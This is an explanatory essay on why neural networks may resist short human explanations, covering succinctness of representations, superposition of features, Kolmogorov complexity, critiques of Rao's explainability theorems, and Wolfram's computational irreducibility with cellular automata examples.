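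Checking helps a great deal, however. If three people do each step separately and accept the majority's answer, all 1,000 steps come out right about three times in four. With thirteen people on each step, all 14 billion would come out right about four times in five. This assumes people make mistakes independently, which is optimistic, since a badly written 7 could mislead everyone who reads it. But small errors usually don't matter much, because the network's output seldom depends on the last digit of any one product. Guarding against errors might therefore make the job ten or twenty times longer, which is a minor problem compared with the 4,400 years.

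If eight billion people shared the 14 billion operations, each would do fewer than two on average, which would take less than 20 seconds. Even with thirteen people checking every step, each person would have under four minutes of work, plus a lot of waiting for other people's results. Humanity could run the model this way, but nobody would understand the result, because each person would have seen only a few numbers.

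### Richardson's weather forecast

During the First World War, the British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson divided the atmosphere into columns and used the laws of physics to try to work out by hand how the air in them would change. *Lewis Fry Richardson*, a page from the École normale supérieure in Paris, quotes his 1922 account. It took him "the best part of six weeks" to draw up the forms and calculate new values for two columns, in an office that was "a heap of hay in a cold rest billet". He thought that an average human computer, with practice, might work ten times faster. He also expected a very large gain from having each person specialise in one simple part of the work.

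Richardson's forecast was badly wrong. According to American Scientist, he calculated that the air pressure at a point in Bavaria would rise by 145 millibars in six hours, but the actual pressure hardly changed. Normal pressure at sea level is about 1,013 millibars, so such a rise was impossible. *Richardson's Forecast-factory* traces the error to problems in his initial data and finds no flaw in his method, which is essentially the one forecasters use today. Richardson blamed errors in the wind data. He could look for the cause because he knew what his numbers stood for, whereas a clerk working with a network's weights would not know what they stood for.

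Richardson then imagined how people might calculate the weather as fast as it happened. The Met Office's *celebrating 100 years of scientific forecasting* describes a huge round hall with a map of the world painted on its walls, where 64,000 people would each compute the weather for a small part of the map. *Richardson's Forecast-factory* later corrected the number to 204,800.

At ten seconds per operation, 64,000 people working day and night would need about 25 days to produce one token from the 7-billion-parameter model. A 500-token answer, a few paragraphs long, would take them nearly 35 years.

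## One function, short in one language and enormous in another

The 14 billion operations that a small language model performs for each token are one way of computing its function. Another way of writing the same function might be short enough for a person to use, or it might be far longer. Computer scientists distinguish a language's expressiveness from its succinctness, where a "language" is any system for representing functions, including logical formulas, computer programs, neural networks and English. Expressiveness is the range of functions the language can represent, and succinctness is how long the shortest representation of a function is in that language. Universality concerns only expressiveness, so it puts no limit on length.

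### Parity

The parity function takes a row of n digits, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if the number of 1s is odd and 0 if it is even. A chain of n − 1 XOR gates can compute it. An XOR gate has two inputs and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The first gate takes the first two digits, and each later gate takes the previous gate's output and the next digit. For 1011, the gates output 1, 0 and 1, so the parity is 1.

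Another language for functions is a list of cases, with "and" inside each case and "or" between them. For three digits, parity has four cases:

- the first digit is 1, the second is 0 and the third is 0; or
- the first is 0, the second is 1 and the third is 0; or
- the first is 0, the second is 0 and the third is 1; or
- all three are 1.

The language can express any yes-or-no function of n digits as a list like this. For parity, though, every case must specify all n digits, because changing any one of them changes the parity. Each case therefore covers exactly one row of digits. Half of the 2ⁿ possible rows have an odd number of 1s, so the list needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ cases.

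| Digits | XOR gates | Cases in the list | Time to read the list at one case a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 seconds |
| 20 | 19 | 524,288 | 6 days |
| 40 | 39 | about 550 billion | about 17,000 years |

The list is long because it can't reuse intermediate results. A circuit that can reuse them computes the parity of n bits with about 4n gates, using the same "and", "or" and "not". It does this by chaining together XORs ("one or the other, but not both"), each of which takes four gates. Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, cites a 1986 proof by Johan Håstad that shallow circuits need exponentially many gates even to approximate parity.

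No language is the shortest for every function. Suppose people wrote functions as groups of digits, with "and" inside each group and XOR between groups. Parity would then need only n groups of one digit each. But "at least one digit is 1", which takes n very short cases in the first language, would take 2ⁿ − 1 groups, or 1,048,575 for 20 digits.

In English, parity takes one short sentence to define. Someone with the list of 524,288 cases could look up any answer but might never notice that it depends on whether the number of 1s is odd.

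### Less expressive but more succinct

A language can be less expressive than another and still be far more succinct. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves this for transformers, the design behind most large language models. The paper compares a simplified transformer, which reads a string of symbols and answers yes or no, with two older kinds of machine. A finite automaton has a fixed list of states and moves between them as it reads each symbol. A recurrent neural network also reads one symbol at a time, but stores its state as a list of numbers with limited precision.

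Recurrent networks are more expressive than the simplified transformer. For example, they can tell whether a string of a's of any length has an even number of them, a version of parity, and the transformer can't. But Bergsträßer and colleagues found families of yes-or-no functions that a small transformer can compute but that require an exponentially larger recurrent network and a doubly exponentially larger finite automaton. As a rough illustration, the exponential of 10 is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and the double exponential is 2¹⁰²⁴, which has 309 digits. Transformers can be this much smaller because they can compare symbols that are far apart in the string, which lets a small one keep track of an enormous count.

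Short representations are often harder to analyse. To find out whether a finite automaton ever outputs "yes", someone can follow the moves from its starting state and see whether they lead to a "yes" state. Bergsträßer and colleagues proved that the same question about transformers is intractable in the worst case. Someone could translate the transformer into an automaton, where the check is simple, but the automaton might be too large to write down.

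### A table of every conversation

Aaronson also estimates the size of the table of every possible conversation that critics of the Chinese Room had in mind. People usually decide very quickly whether they are talking to someone conscious, so he generously assumes that two people never exchange more than 10²⁰ bits before deciding. The table is then finite and its answers are computable, so nobody can use computability theory to prove that a machine can't talk like a person.

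The table would have about 2 to the power 10²⁰ entries, a number with roughly 30 quintillion digits. Aaronson cites an estimate that no observable process can involve more than about 10¹²² bits, a number with only 123 digits.

A critic of AI could still argue that nothing much better than the table exists, so any program able to talk like a person would need resources that grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. When Aaronson wrote, he saw no compelling evidence for this, and thought that even if it were true, mathematicians had little hope of proving it with what they knew. Language models have since made the idea very hard to believe. A model with 7 billion parameters can hold a conversation and takes up 112 billion bits, while the table for the same function would not fit in the universe.

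### Wide networks and deep networks

Neural networks can also work much like tables. In 1989, George Cybenko proved that a network with a single layer of units between its input and its output can approximate any continuous function (one whose output never jumps) as closely as desired on a bounded range of inputs. *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (Mukherjee and Talukdar, 2026) surveys this and later results of the same kind, known as universal approximation theorems. The theorems guarantee that a wide enough network exists, but not that anyone could build it.

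In the simplest proof, the width comes from using one unit for each piece of the function's input range. For a function of one number between 0 and 1 whose slope is never steeper than 10, cutting that range into 1,000 equal pieces and treating the function as constant on each gives an error of at most 0.01. A network can do this with 1,000 units, each of which switches on at the start of a piece and adds the change from the previous piece.

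With more inputs, the pieces become cells in a grid. One construction that Mukherjee and Talukdar describe works as a lookup table with one entry per cell. It needs about (1/δ)ᵈ units, where d is the number of inputs and δ is the width of a cell. If δ is 0.1, that is a million units for 6 inputs and 10¹⁰⁰ for 100 inputs, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Many functions need far fewer units than this. Andrew Barron showed in 1993 that, for functions that don't oscillate too much in a certain technical sense, the average squared error of the best network with m units falls at least as fast as 1/m, regardless of the number of inputs.

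The size of the network needed to compute a function also depends on the number of layers. For every whole number k, Telgarsky constructs a deep network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units in total. For inputs between 0 and 1, the outputs of any network of the same kind with at most k layers and 2ᵏ units differ from the deep network's by at least 1/64 on average.

| k | Deep network | Units that a k-layer network needs to get closer |
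|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,008 layers, 3,012 units | more than 1,024 |
| 20 | 16,008 layers, 24,012 units | more than 1,048,576 |
| 40 | 128,008 layers, 192,012 units | more than 1.1 trillion |

At k = 10 the theorem doesn't rule out a shallow network smaller than the deep one, but by k = 40 the shallow network has to be millions of times larger.

The deep network repeats one small module, which doubles any number up to ½ and turns any larger number x into 2(1 − x). For example, 0.3 becomes 0.6, and 0.6 becomes 0.8. On a graph, the module's output rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, like a tent. Feeding the output through the module again gives two tents side by side, and every further pass doubles the number of peaks. Twenty passes give 524,288 peaks. A module needs only three units in two layers, and the deep network is a chain of k³ + 4 modules.

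Adding units to a layer adds peaks much more slowly than adding layers does. Telgarsky showed in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (2015) that if one function's graph has k straight pieces and another's has l, their sum has at most k + l pieces, but feeding one into the other can give k × l. A network with few layers therefore has too few pieces to follow all the peaks. Over a long stretch where the shallow network's output stays above ½, the deep network's output keeps crossing ½, so the two outputs are on opposite sides of ½ about half the time.

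This theorem is about which networks exist. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that it does not cover training, which might never find functions like these. The functions are also unusually steep, but Eldan and Shamir, in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks* (2015), proved an exponential gap between two-layer and three-layer networks for much gentler functions of many inputs.

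Many of the explanations that people find readable, such as a list of if–then rules or a weighted sum of factors, are shallow in the same sense. For some deep networks, an accurate explanation of that kind would have to be exponentially long. But people can also use deeper explanations. "Fold the line in half, stretch it back to its old length, and repeat" is a good explanation of Telgarsky's deep network. This explanation is short because all the modules are the same, whereas the layers of a trained network usually have different weights.

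### Many features in few neurons

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as whether a text is in French. People could study a network one neuron at a time if each unit, or neuron, stood for one feature, but many neurons respond to several unrelated features. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on it.

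Two neurons can store three features. The values of the two neurons give the position of a point on a sheet of paper. Three arrows of equal length run from the centre of the sheet, 120 degrees apart, one for each feature. Storing a feature moves the point along that feature's arrow. Reading a feature means measuring how far the point has moved in the direction of its arrow and replacing any negative reading with zero.

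| Features present | Readings | After replacing negatives with zero |
|---|---|---|
| first only | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| first and second | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| all three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The readings are perfect when one feature is present and half as strong as they should be when two are. When all three are present, the point returns to the centre and the information is lost. Superposition therefore works only if few features are present at once.

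How many features a layer can store depends on how the network reads them. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) assumes that at most k of m features are present at once and that the network reads each one with a single weighted sum. It proves that the number of neurons must grow at least in proportion to (k²/log k) × log(m/k), and that growth in proportion to k² × log m is enough. By the second formula, squaring m only doubles the number of neurons, but doubling k quadruples it. If the network reads the features in a more elaborate way, growth in proportion to k × log(m/k) is enough. In both cases, the number of features can be exponential in the number of neurons.

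A network needs many more neurons to compute new features than to store the same number of them. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) studied networks that compute many conditions of the form "both of these features are present". They proved, by counting possibilities, that a network with n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n of these conditions, ignoring constant factors. Suppose one network design can compute any list of m conditions, in any order, given the right weights. The order alone can vary in m! ways (m × (m − 1) × … × 1), so the weights must contain about m log m bits to specify one. The number of weights grows only with n², which limits m.

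Shi and colleagues stress that this limit applies to designs that must handle every list, and that a network for one particular list can be smaller. For example, the network in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) approximately computes the condition for every possible pair of m features, roughly m²/2 conditions, with about m^(2/3) neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors. "Every possible pair" is a short rule, so the weights don't have to encode a long arbitrary list.

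The ignored factors can be huge. For an easier version of the task, where each input feature has its own neuron, Shi and colleagues calculate that the logarithmic factor alone is about 25 billion for a million features.

Unpacking superposition requires giving every feature its own place. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) measures how far a layer is from this by dividing the number of neurons it would need to avoid interference by the number it has. Five equally important features in two neurons give a ratio of 2.5. Adler and Shavit's limit of n²/log n allows much larger ratios. Ignoring constant factors, the limit for a layer of 4,096 neurons is about 1.4 million features, or about 340 per neuron.

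Adler and Shavit also cite a study that identified about twelve million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from 2024. The researchers thought the full number was probably orders of magnitude higher. Reading a one-minute description of each of the twelve million would take nearly 23 years without a break. But only a few features are present in any one input, so an account of a single answer could be short even if the full list of features is enormous, just as one path through a large decision tree can be short.

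### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object or function is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces or computes it, however long that program runs. It is meant to be a measure of length that hardly depends on the language. A million alternating 0s and 1s have low complexity because a very short program can print them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity close to a million bits, because there are far fewer short programs than possible results.

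The measure still depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant, a result known as the invariance theorem. A program written in language A can run on a machine that uses language B if a simulator for A is put in front of it. A function's shortest program in B is therefore longer than its shortest program in A by at most the length of the simulator, which is the same for every function. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, argues that the constant becomes negligible for sufficiently complex functions, and takes Kolmogorov complexity to correspond to the least mental effort needed to understand a function.

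The constant may not be negligible for a particular person and a particular network. Suppose a programming language has a one-letter command that runs a specific 7-billion-parameter model. The model's complexity in that language is only a few bits. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a simulator for the language would have to contain the model. For a person, the counterpart of the simulator is everything they would have to learn to understand the short description, which could be as long as the network itself.

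Kolmogorov complexity also ignores running time, which matters a great deal to people. In 2011, the largest known prime was 2^43,112,609 − 1. As Aaronson observes, "the first prime larger than that" specifies exactly one number. A short program is certain to find it, but nobody knows an efficient method that is guaranteed to produce its digits. Conversely, a telephone directory has high complexity, yet anyone can use it in seconds. A variant of the measure accounts for time and memory.

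No one can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general. People can show that a function has a short program by finding one, but they can hardly ever prove that a long program is the shortest possible.

### Whether a shorter explanation must be wrong

Rao uses Kolmogorov complexity to derive limits on explanation. Rao defines an explanation as a function that approximates the model and is simple enough for people to interpret. Under the complexity gap theorem, an explanation whose complexity is lower than the model's by more than a certain constant must give a different output from the model for at least one input.

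If the explanation and the model agreed on every input, the explanation's program would also compute the model's function. That is impossible, because the explanation's program is shorter than the shortest program that computes the model's function.

The theorem is correct, but it is little more than the definition of "shortest". It also doesn't rule out a perfect explanation that is much shorter than the network. For example, a network with a million weights might compute the parity of 40 binary digits without a mistake. A one-line program computes the same function, so the function's complexity is tiny, and "it checks whether the number of 1s is odd" explains the network's outputs perfectly.

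Applying the theorem to a real network requires knowing the network's complexity. Rao estimates it by counting the weights and the bits in each, but this gives only an upper limit. The training code and training data together are another program for the same function, if running the code repeats the training exactly. For a small language model, this program probably isn't shorter, because trillions of tokens of text take up more space than the model's weights. It could be much shorter for a system that learned Go purely by playing against itself, since the only data it needs is the rules.

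The Go example also shows that a function can have low complexity in this sense and still be hard to understand. If the training code were the shortest program, it would be the shortest explanation without errors. Yet people could read all of it without learning why the trained network prefers one move to another, and running it might take thousands of processors days.

The theorem guarantees only one error, and the error may be small. Rao's lower limit on the worst error is the smallest possible difference between two outputs, which is 0.0001 for a model that reports probabilities to four decimal places. Errors can also be rare. Suppose a network computes the parity of 40 binary digits correctly except on 1,000 arbitrary inputs. A perfect explanation has to list the exceptions, which takes up to 40,000 bits. The short explanation "it checks whether the number of 1s is odd" is wrong for about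 one input in a billion. Those errors would be harmless in most uses, but not if somebody had planted the exceptions as secret passwords.

Rao's counting argument gives a stronger result for random functions, which assign a random yes or no to each of the 2ⁿ possible rows of n digits. Any explanation shorter than about 18% of 2ⁿ bits is almost certain to be wrong for at least a quarter of the inputs, so random functions are impossible to explain briefly, even roughly. Rao claims the same error rate for explanations up to about 2ⁿ − n bits, but that can't be right. An explanation only slightly shorter than 2ⁿ bits could store nearly all the answers and guess the rest, so it would be wrong for very few inputs. Trained networks are not random functions, though, since a language model's weights are vastly shorter than the table of its answers.

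Rao shows that a function whose slope never exceeds a fixed limit never needs an explanation longer than a grid with one stored value per cell. That grid grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Some of these functions do need descriptions that long, but a function that always gives the same answer, and so has zero slope, can be explained in one line for any number of inputs.

Rao also concludes that an explanation of a model's behaviour near a single input can be far shorter than one of the whole model. This is clearly true very close to the input, where the output barely changes and "the answer stays about the same" is accurate enough. For larger neighbourhoods, Rao's proof relies on a program that returns a different value for each small region, but Rao doesn't count the bits needed to store those values.

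From these results Rao derives a theorem about regulation, which says that no rules can allow unrestricted AI capabilities and also ensure both negligible error and explanations that people can interpret. The theorem depends on treating "interpretable" as "shorter than some fixed number of bits". A regulator could reasonably care more about which errors an explanation makes, and whether people can use it, than about its length.

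### Human language as a representation language

English can express anything a programming language can, if only because people can read a program aloud. Someone could describe a neural network completely in English by reading out all its weights. The length of the description is what matters, and it depends partly on which concepts already have words.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives a theorem relating the size of a vocabulary to the length of descriptions. The theorem was developed for the features of language models, but the paper also explains it informally in terms of words. Suppose a vocabulary can describe every situation exactly with at most K words, and every combination of K words fits some situation. Then any smaller vocabulary that still describes every situation exactly must sometimes use at least 2K words.

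Peng and colleagues describe someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree" for it. This saves a word until the person wants to describe a tree on its own. They then need another word, "nosidewalk", to cancel part of the first one, and they would have done better with "tree" and "sidewalk". The researchers suggest that pressures like this help explain why nearly all human languages have words for the same basic concepts, such as "river", "red" and "to drink".

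A network's features may not match human words. People can still describe a feature they have no word for using the words they have, but the description may be long, especially when features depend on other features. Suppose each feature in a 20-layer network combines two features from the layer below, and people have words only for the inputs. Describing one feature in the top layer could then take 2²⁰, or about a million, words.

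People can avoid this by naming features as they go. If the description reuses the same few features, a few dozen definitions might be enough, just as 19 XOR gates replace 524,288 cases. If every part is different, the description needs about a million definitions, and naming the parts doesn't make it shorter. Even when a few dozen definitions are enough, people have to learn each new word before they can understand the definitions that use it.

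## Computational irreducibility: when every step has to be taken

A rule can fit on one line and still take a long time to use, because people may have to apply it billions of times to get an answer. Sometimes they can skip most of that work. For example, astronomers have a formula that gives an idealised planet's position at any date, so they don't need to follow it hour by hour to find out where it will be in a century. A process is computationally irreducible if nobody can find its later states with substantially less work than running it step by step.

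The idea comes from the physicist Stephen Wolfram. In *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* (1985), he argued that a shortcut for predicting a physical system requires a more sophisticated calculation than any the system can carry out itself. Some physical systems can act as universal computers, and he thought that no calculation is more sophisticated than theirs, so they can have no general shortcut. He also suspected that irreducible systems are the norm in physics and that few systems have handy formulas. He wrote in *A New Kind of Science* (2002) that nobody can predict an irreducible system "except by going through almost as many steps of computation" as the system itself.

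### Elementary cellular automata

Wolfram's main examples are elementary cellular automata. Each one consists of a row of cells, black (1) or white (0), and a rule for making the next row. The colour of a new cell depends on the cell directly above it and that cell's two neighbours. These three cells can be coloured in eight ways, and a rule sets the new cell's colour for each, so there are 2⁸, or 256, rules. A rule's number is its eight new colours read as a binary number.

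| Three cells above | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 90 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Rule 90 makes a cell black if exactly one of the two cells diagonally above it is black. Under Rule 30, a cell copies the colour of its upper-left neighbour if the cells directly above it and to its upper right are both white, and otherwise takes the opposite colour.

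A pattern that starts from one black cell can spread by one cell on each side at every step. Working out the first t rows therefore takes about t² cell updates.

### Rule 90 has a shortcut

Rule 90 produces a pattern of nested triangles when it starts from a single black cell. Anyone can find the colour of a given cell without drawing the rest.

A route runs down from the starting cell, moving one place left or right at each step. Under Rule 90, two routes that meet cancel out, so a cell is black exactly when an odd number of routes lead to it. All routes with j moves to the right out of t end at the same cell, and the number of them is an entry in row t of Pascal's triangle, where each number is the sum of the two above it. For t = 5, the entries are 1, 5, 10, 10, 5 and 1. The cell for j = 1 is black because 5 is odd, and the cell for j = 2 is white because 10 is even.

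An even quicker method, which Wolfram traces to nineteenth-century mathematicians such as Édouard Lucas, uses t and j written in binary. The cell is black exactly when t has a 1 in every place where j has a 1. For t = 5, which is 101 in binary, the cell for j = 1 (001) is black, and the cell for j = 2 (010) is white because 5 has a 0 in the middle place.

The same comparison works on row 1,000,000, where t is 11110100001001000000 in binary. The cell for j = 576, or 1001000000, is black, and the cell for j = 577, or 1001000001, is white. A person can check this in a minute, whereas filling in all the rows at one cell a second would take about 32,000 years.

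### Nobody knows a shortcut for Rule 30

Rule 30 differs from Rule 90 in only two of its eight outputs, but its pattern looks very different. Regular stripes form on the left, while most of the rest looks random. The first ten cells down the centre column are black, black, white, black, black, black, white, white, black and black. Of the first billion cells in that column, 500,025,038 are black.

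Wolfram spent a long time looking for a way to compute the colour of a Rule 30 cell directly. His lack of progress first made him think of computational irreducibility.

Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, offered $30,000 in prizes for answers to three questions about the centre column:

1. Does it ever settle into a repeating pattern?
2. Are black and white equally common in the long run?
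3. Does finding the nth cell always take at least about n steps of work?

All three were still open in October 2026, according to *Rule 30*, a web page from the research project Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler. In March, a self-published paper, *Rule 30 Resolved* (2026), had claimed to settle the rule's behaviour.

Even if the answer to the third question is yes, a large shortcut could still exist. Running Rule 30 for n rows takes about n² updates, so a method that took n steps would find the millionth cell in a million steps instead of a trillion.

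Failure to find a shortcut, even after a long search, is only weak evidence that none exists. Wolfram recounts that until the 1990s people assumed that finding the nth digit of π required computing all the earlier ones. In 1995 Simon Plouffe discovered a method that skips them. This method still takes at least about n steps, so a method can avoid computing the earlier results without saving much time.

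### A formal definition

The phrase "running it step by step" is imprecise. A program could run Rule 30 with black and white swapped, then swap the colours back at the end. It would never write down any of Rule 30's earlier rows, but it wouldn't be a shortcut.

Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, dealt with this by requiring a program to pass through something close to the earlier states. Zwirn (2013), in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, revised their definition. The revised version works as follows:

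1. Take all the programs that can output the nth state of the process for every n. A program for just one value of n doesn't count, because it could simply print a stored answer.
2. Some of these programs write down the first state, the second state and so on, in order, until they reach the nth. These are enumerating programs. For Rule 30, the fastest ones take about n² steps.
3. A program is close to an enumerating one if it writes down n intermediate results in order, and a single conversion program can quickly turn each of them into the matching state. "Quickly" means in no more than about the average time per state that the fastest program of any kind needs.
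4. The process is strongly irreducible if every program in step 1 is close to an enumerating one, apart from a possible last conversion to get the output.

The colour-swapping program is close to an enumerating one, because converting each of its rows only requires swapping the colours back.

The 2011 version required the conversion to be much faster than the average time per state. That was too strict for automata such as Rule 30. Just writing out a row takes about as long as computing it from the previous row, so no conversion could have been fast enough.

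Zwirn also defined a weaker form of irreducibility, in which programs have to pass through the earlier states for infinitely many values of n, but not all. An example is a process whose answer is hard to compute for every odd n and is 1 for every even n.

He then proved that no program can compute the nth state of a strongly irreducible process faster than the best enumerating program by more than a constant factor. By definition, any program that computes the nth state produces something close to each earlier state on the way. Running the conversion program at each of those points turns the original program into an enumerating one and multiplies its running time by at most a constant. If the original were faster than the best enumerating program by more than that constant, the converted version would also be faster than the best, which is impossible.

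The proof applies only to processes that meet the definition, and nobody has shown that Rule 30 or Rule 110 does. In *Explaining Emergence*, Zwirn (2023) called it an open problem to prove that even one function is irreducible in this sense.

Some plausible candidates for computational irreducibility fail because they have shortcuts. Zwirn and Delahaye's list included the powers of 2 written in decimal, but someone can compute 2¹⁰⁰⁰ with 14 multiplications instead of 999 doublings, because it is the square of 2⁵⁰⁰, which is the square of 2²⁵⁰, and so on. With fast multiplication methods, this saves a great deal of time for large powers. Zwirn later noted that computing a power of 3 also doesn't require computing all the earlier ones.

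### What the time hierarchy theorem proves

Theorists can prove that no general method exists for skipping ahead in programs. Suppose a program F could predict, in far fewer than a million steps, what any program will answer within a million steps. Someone could then write a program D that takes the text of any program, uses F to predict what that program answers when given its own text, and gives the opposite answer.

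When D runs on its own text, it finishes within a million steps because F is fast, so F must predict D's answer correctly. But D gives the opposite of whatever F predicts, so F can't exist.

The time hierarchy theorem turns this kind of argument into exact limits. For example, machines can compute some yes-or-no functions in about n²(log n)² steps but not in about n² steps. Zwirn and Delahaye use the theorem to show that nobody can speed up a universal machine in general by more than a factor of about (log n)². For n = 1,000,000, that factor is about 400, ignoring constants.

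So functions without large shortcuts exist. However, the proof constructs them specifically to defeat prediction, and it limits only how fast a program can compute them. It doesn't show that the program has to pass through any particular earlier states.

### Rule 110 and parallel computing

Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110, a cellular automaton, is universal, meaning that it can carry out any computation given the right starting row. A fast way to predict Rule 110 from every starting row would then seem to give a fast way to predict what any program will do.

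This argument depends on the overhead, meaning how many extra steps the simulation takes. In Cook's construction, Rule 110 could need exponentially more steps than the machine it simulated. A method could therefore skip nearly all of Rule 110's steps and still be no faster than running the original machine. In 2006 Turlough Neary and Damien Woods reduced the overhead to a polynomial. But if simulating T steps of the original machine takes T² steps of Rule 110, the argument only rules out predicting the result of those T² steps in far fewer than T steps.

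It also covers only the hardest starting rows. Under Rule 110 an all-white row stays white forever, which we can know without running the rule. Universality doesn't settle whether there is a shortcut when the row starts with a single black cell.

Neary and Woods's result means that predicting Rule 110 is P-complete. This makes it one of the hardest problems in P when theorists compare difficulty by translating one problem into another, using methods too weak to solve the problems themselves. Theorists believe, but have not proved, that P-complete problems are inherently sequential, meaning that even a huge number of computers working together couldn't solve them dramatically faster.

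With one clerk for each cell, clerks could work out a whole row of Rule 110 at once, but they would have to finish it before starting the next, and hiring more clerks wouldn't help. P-completeness is about this limit on sharing work, in the worst case over all starting rows. Irreducibility is about whether any program can save work on one process from one starting state, so proving that a problem is P-complete doesn't prove that a particular run is irreducible.

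### Chaos, randomness and other kinds of difficulty

In a chaotic system, small errors in measuring the starting state grow until predictions are useless. Wolfram distinguishes this from irreducibility, which can make prediction slow even when the starting state is known exactly, as it is when Rule 30 runs from one black cell.

A system can also be chaotic and have a shortcut. The logistic map turns a number x between 0 and 1 into 4x(1 − x), so 0.3 becomes 0.84 and then 0.5376. Tiny differences in the starting number x₀ soon lead to very different results. Yet the nth value is exactly sin²(2ⁿ arcsin √x₀). Zwirn and Delahaye suggest that a version that keeps only a limited number of digits may be irreducible, because rounding at every step makes this formula inexact.

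A sequence can also look random without being computationally irreducible. Champernowne's number, 0.123456789101112..., comes from writing the whole numbers one after another. In the long run, every digit is equally common, and so is every block of digits of a given length. But it is easy to find the thousandth digit without writing out the first 999. The one-digit and two-digit numbers take up 189 digits, which leaves 811. The next 270 numbers, from 100 to 369, take up 810 more, so the thousandth digit is the 3 at the start of 370.

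Rule 30's pattern isn't random in the Kolmogorov sense, because a very short program generates all of it. Wolfram points out that a short description gives people a shortcut only if they can get the feature they want from it with a short computation.

A question is undecidable if no program can answer it correctly in every case, however long it runs. Many undecidable questions are about what happens eventually. For example, no program can tell, for every starting pattern in John Conway's Game of Life (a two-dimensional cellular automaton), whether the pattern will ever die out. But a computer can always find out what the pattern looks like after 1,000 steps by running it, and irreducibility concerns how much work it takes to find this out.

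NP-hard problems usually involve searching through many possibilities. One example is finding a starting row that produces a given string of ten cells after 20 steps. Those ten cells depend on 50 cells in the starting row, so there are 2⁵⁰, or about a quadrillion, possibilities to try, though each is easy to check. Wolfram noted that this kind of problem is in general NP-complete for universal cellular automata, which makes it as hard as any problem in NP.

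If P and NP were equal, people could do such searches efficiently, but the time hierarchy theorem would still limit skipping ahead. In January, Wolfram wrote in *P vs. NP and the Difficulty of Computation* (2026) that half a century of work had brought almost no progress on the question. It is still open, although AI has since solved other famous problems, such as the Riemann hypothesis (Euronews, *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time*, 2026).

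*Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (Zenil, Soler-Toscano and Joosten, 2011) explains why ordinary complexity classes can't replace the concept of irreducibility. Those classes describe how running time grows with input size, so a single machine with one fixed input doesn't belong to any of them. People can still ask whether there is a faster way to find out what that machine will do.

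### The Principle of Computational Equivalence

Wolfram thinks irreducibility is common because of his Principle of Computational Equivalence, which holds that almost all processes that are not obviously simple perform equally sophisticated computations. He bases this largely on how many kinds of system turn out to be universal, including some with very simple rules. If he is right, scientists and their computers are no more sophisticated than many of the systems they study. He infers that they usually can't predict those systems' behavior much faster than the systems produce it.

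One complaint is that the principle is vague. A critic's web page, *Wolfram's Principle of Computational Equivalence*, notes that Wolfram states the principle only in words, but accepts that the same is true of the Church–Turing thesis. The comparison is a little generous to Wolfram, because the Church–Turing thesis is backed by exact definitions that agree with each other, while his "sophistication" has no exact definition.

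A more serious problem is that universality doesn't measure how long a computation takes. A scientist's computer can't compute anything that Rule 110 can't, but it may still be faster. The time hierarchy theorem limits how much faster a method can be, but only if the method has to work on every program.

The principle also depends on which processes look simple to people. Wolfram himself found a class of systems that look complex but have shortcuts. He suspects such systems are very rare, though nobody has a good way to count them. Zwirn reports that Reisinger and colleagues took a game with a known shortcut and rewrote it in an equivalent form that seemed irreducible. Someone who had seen only the rewritten form might have concluded that the game had no shortcut.

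Zenil and colleagues find it unclear whether Wolfram means that shortcuts don't exist or only that nobody knows of any. They think the second reading fits his original argument. On that reading, calling a process irreducible describes what people currently know, and a discovery like Plouffe's could change that.

Wolfram expects the principle to seem almost obvious one day, but the evidence so far mostly concerns universality. In 2007, for example, someone won an earlier prize of his by proving that a particular, extremely simple Turing machine is universal. Results like this make it more plausible that simple systems can often compute anything. They are much weaker evidence about how often a particular run of such a system has no shortcut.

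### What irreducibility means for people

An irreducible process can be short. Someone who updates one cell a second can finish the first 100 rows of Rule 30 in under three hours, and the first 1,000 in about 12 days without a break. If Rule 30 is irreducible, they can't avoid most of that work, but a computer that updates a billion cells a second can do all 1,000 rows for them in a thousandth of a second.

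But because the work grows with the square of the number of rows, a computer a thousand times faster computes only about 32 times as many rows in the same time.

A cleverer description of the exact process helps much less. For example, a table could be used to jump ten rows at a time, which would cut the work about tenfold. Because a cell depends on 21 cells ten rows above it, the table would need 2²¹, or about two million, entries. A table for jumping 20 rows would need about two trillion. Irreducibility allows savings like these because it is defined only up to constant factors, but a small saving in time requires a far longer description.

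Zwirn and Delahaye draw a much stronger conclusion. They suggest that if the process leading from inanimate matter to life is irreducible, nobody can understand life, because understanding something means being able to predict it or at least anticipate it intuitively. Zwirn later wrote, more cautiously, that understanding is partly the ability to simulate a process in one's head. That may be true of one kind of understanding, but people can also know why something must happen without being able to say what comes next. They can sometimes predict large-scale features even when they can't predict every cell.

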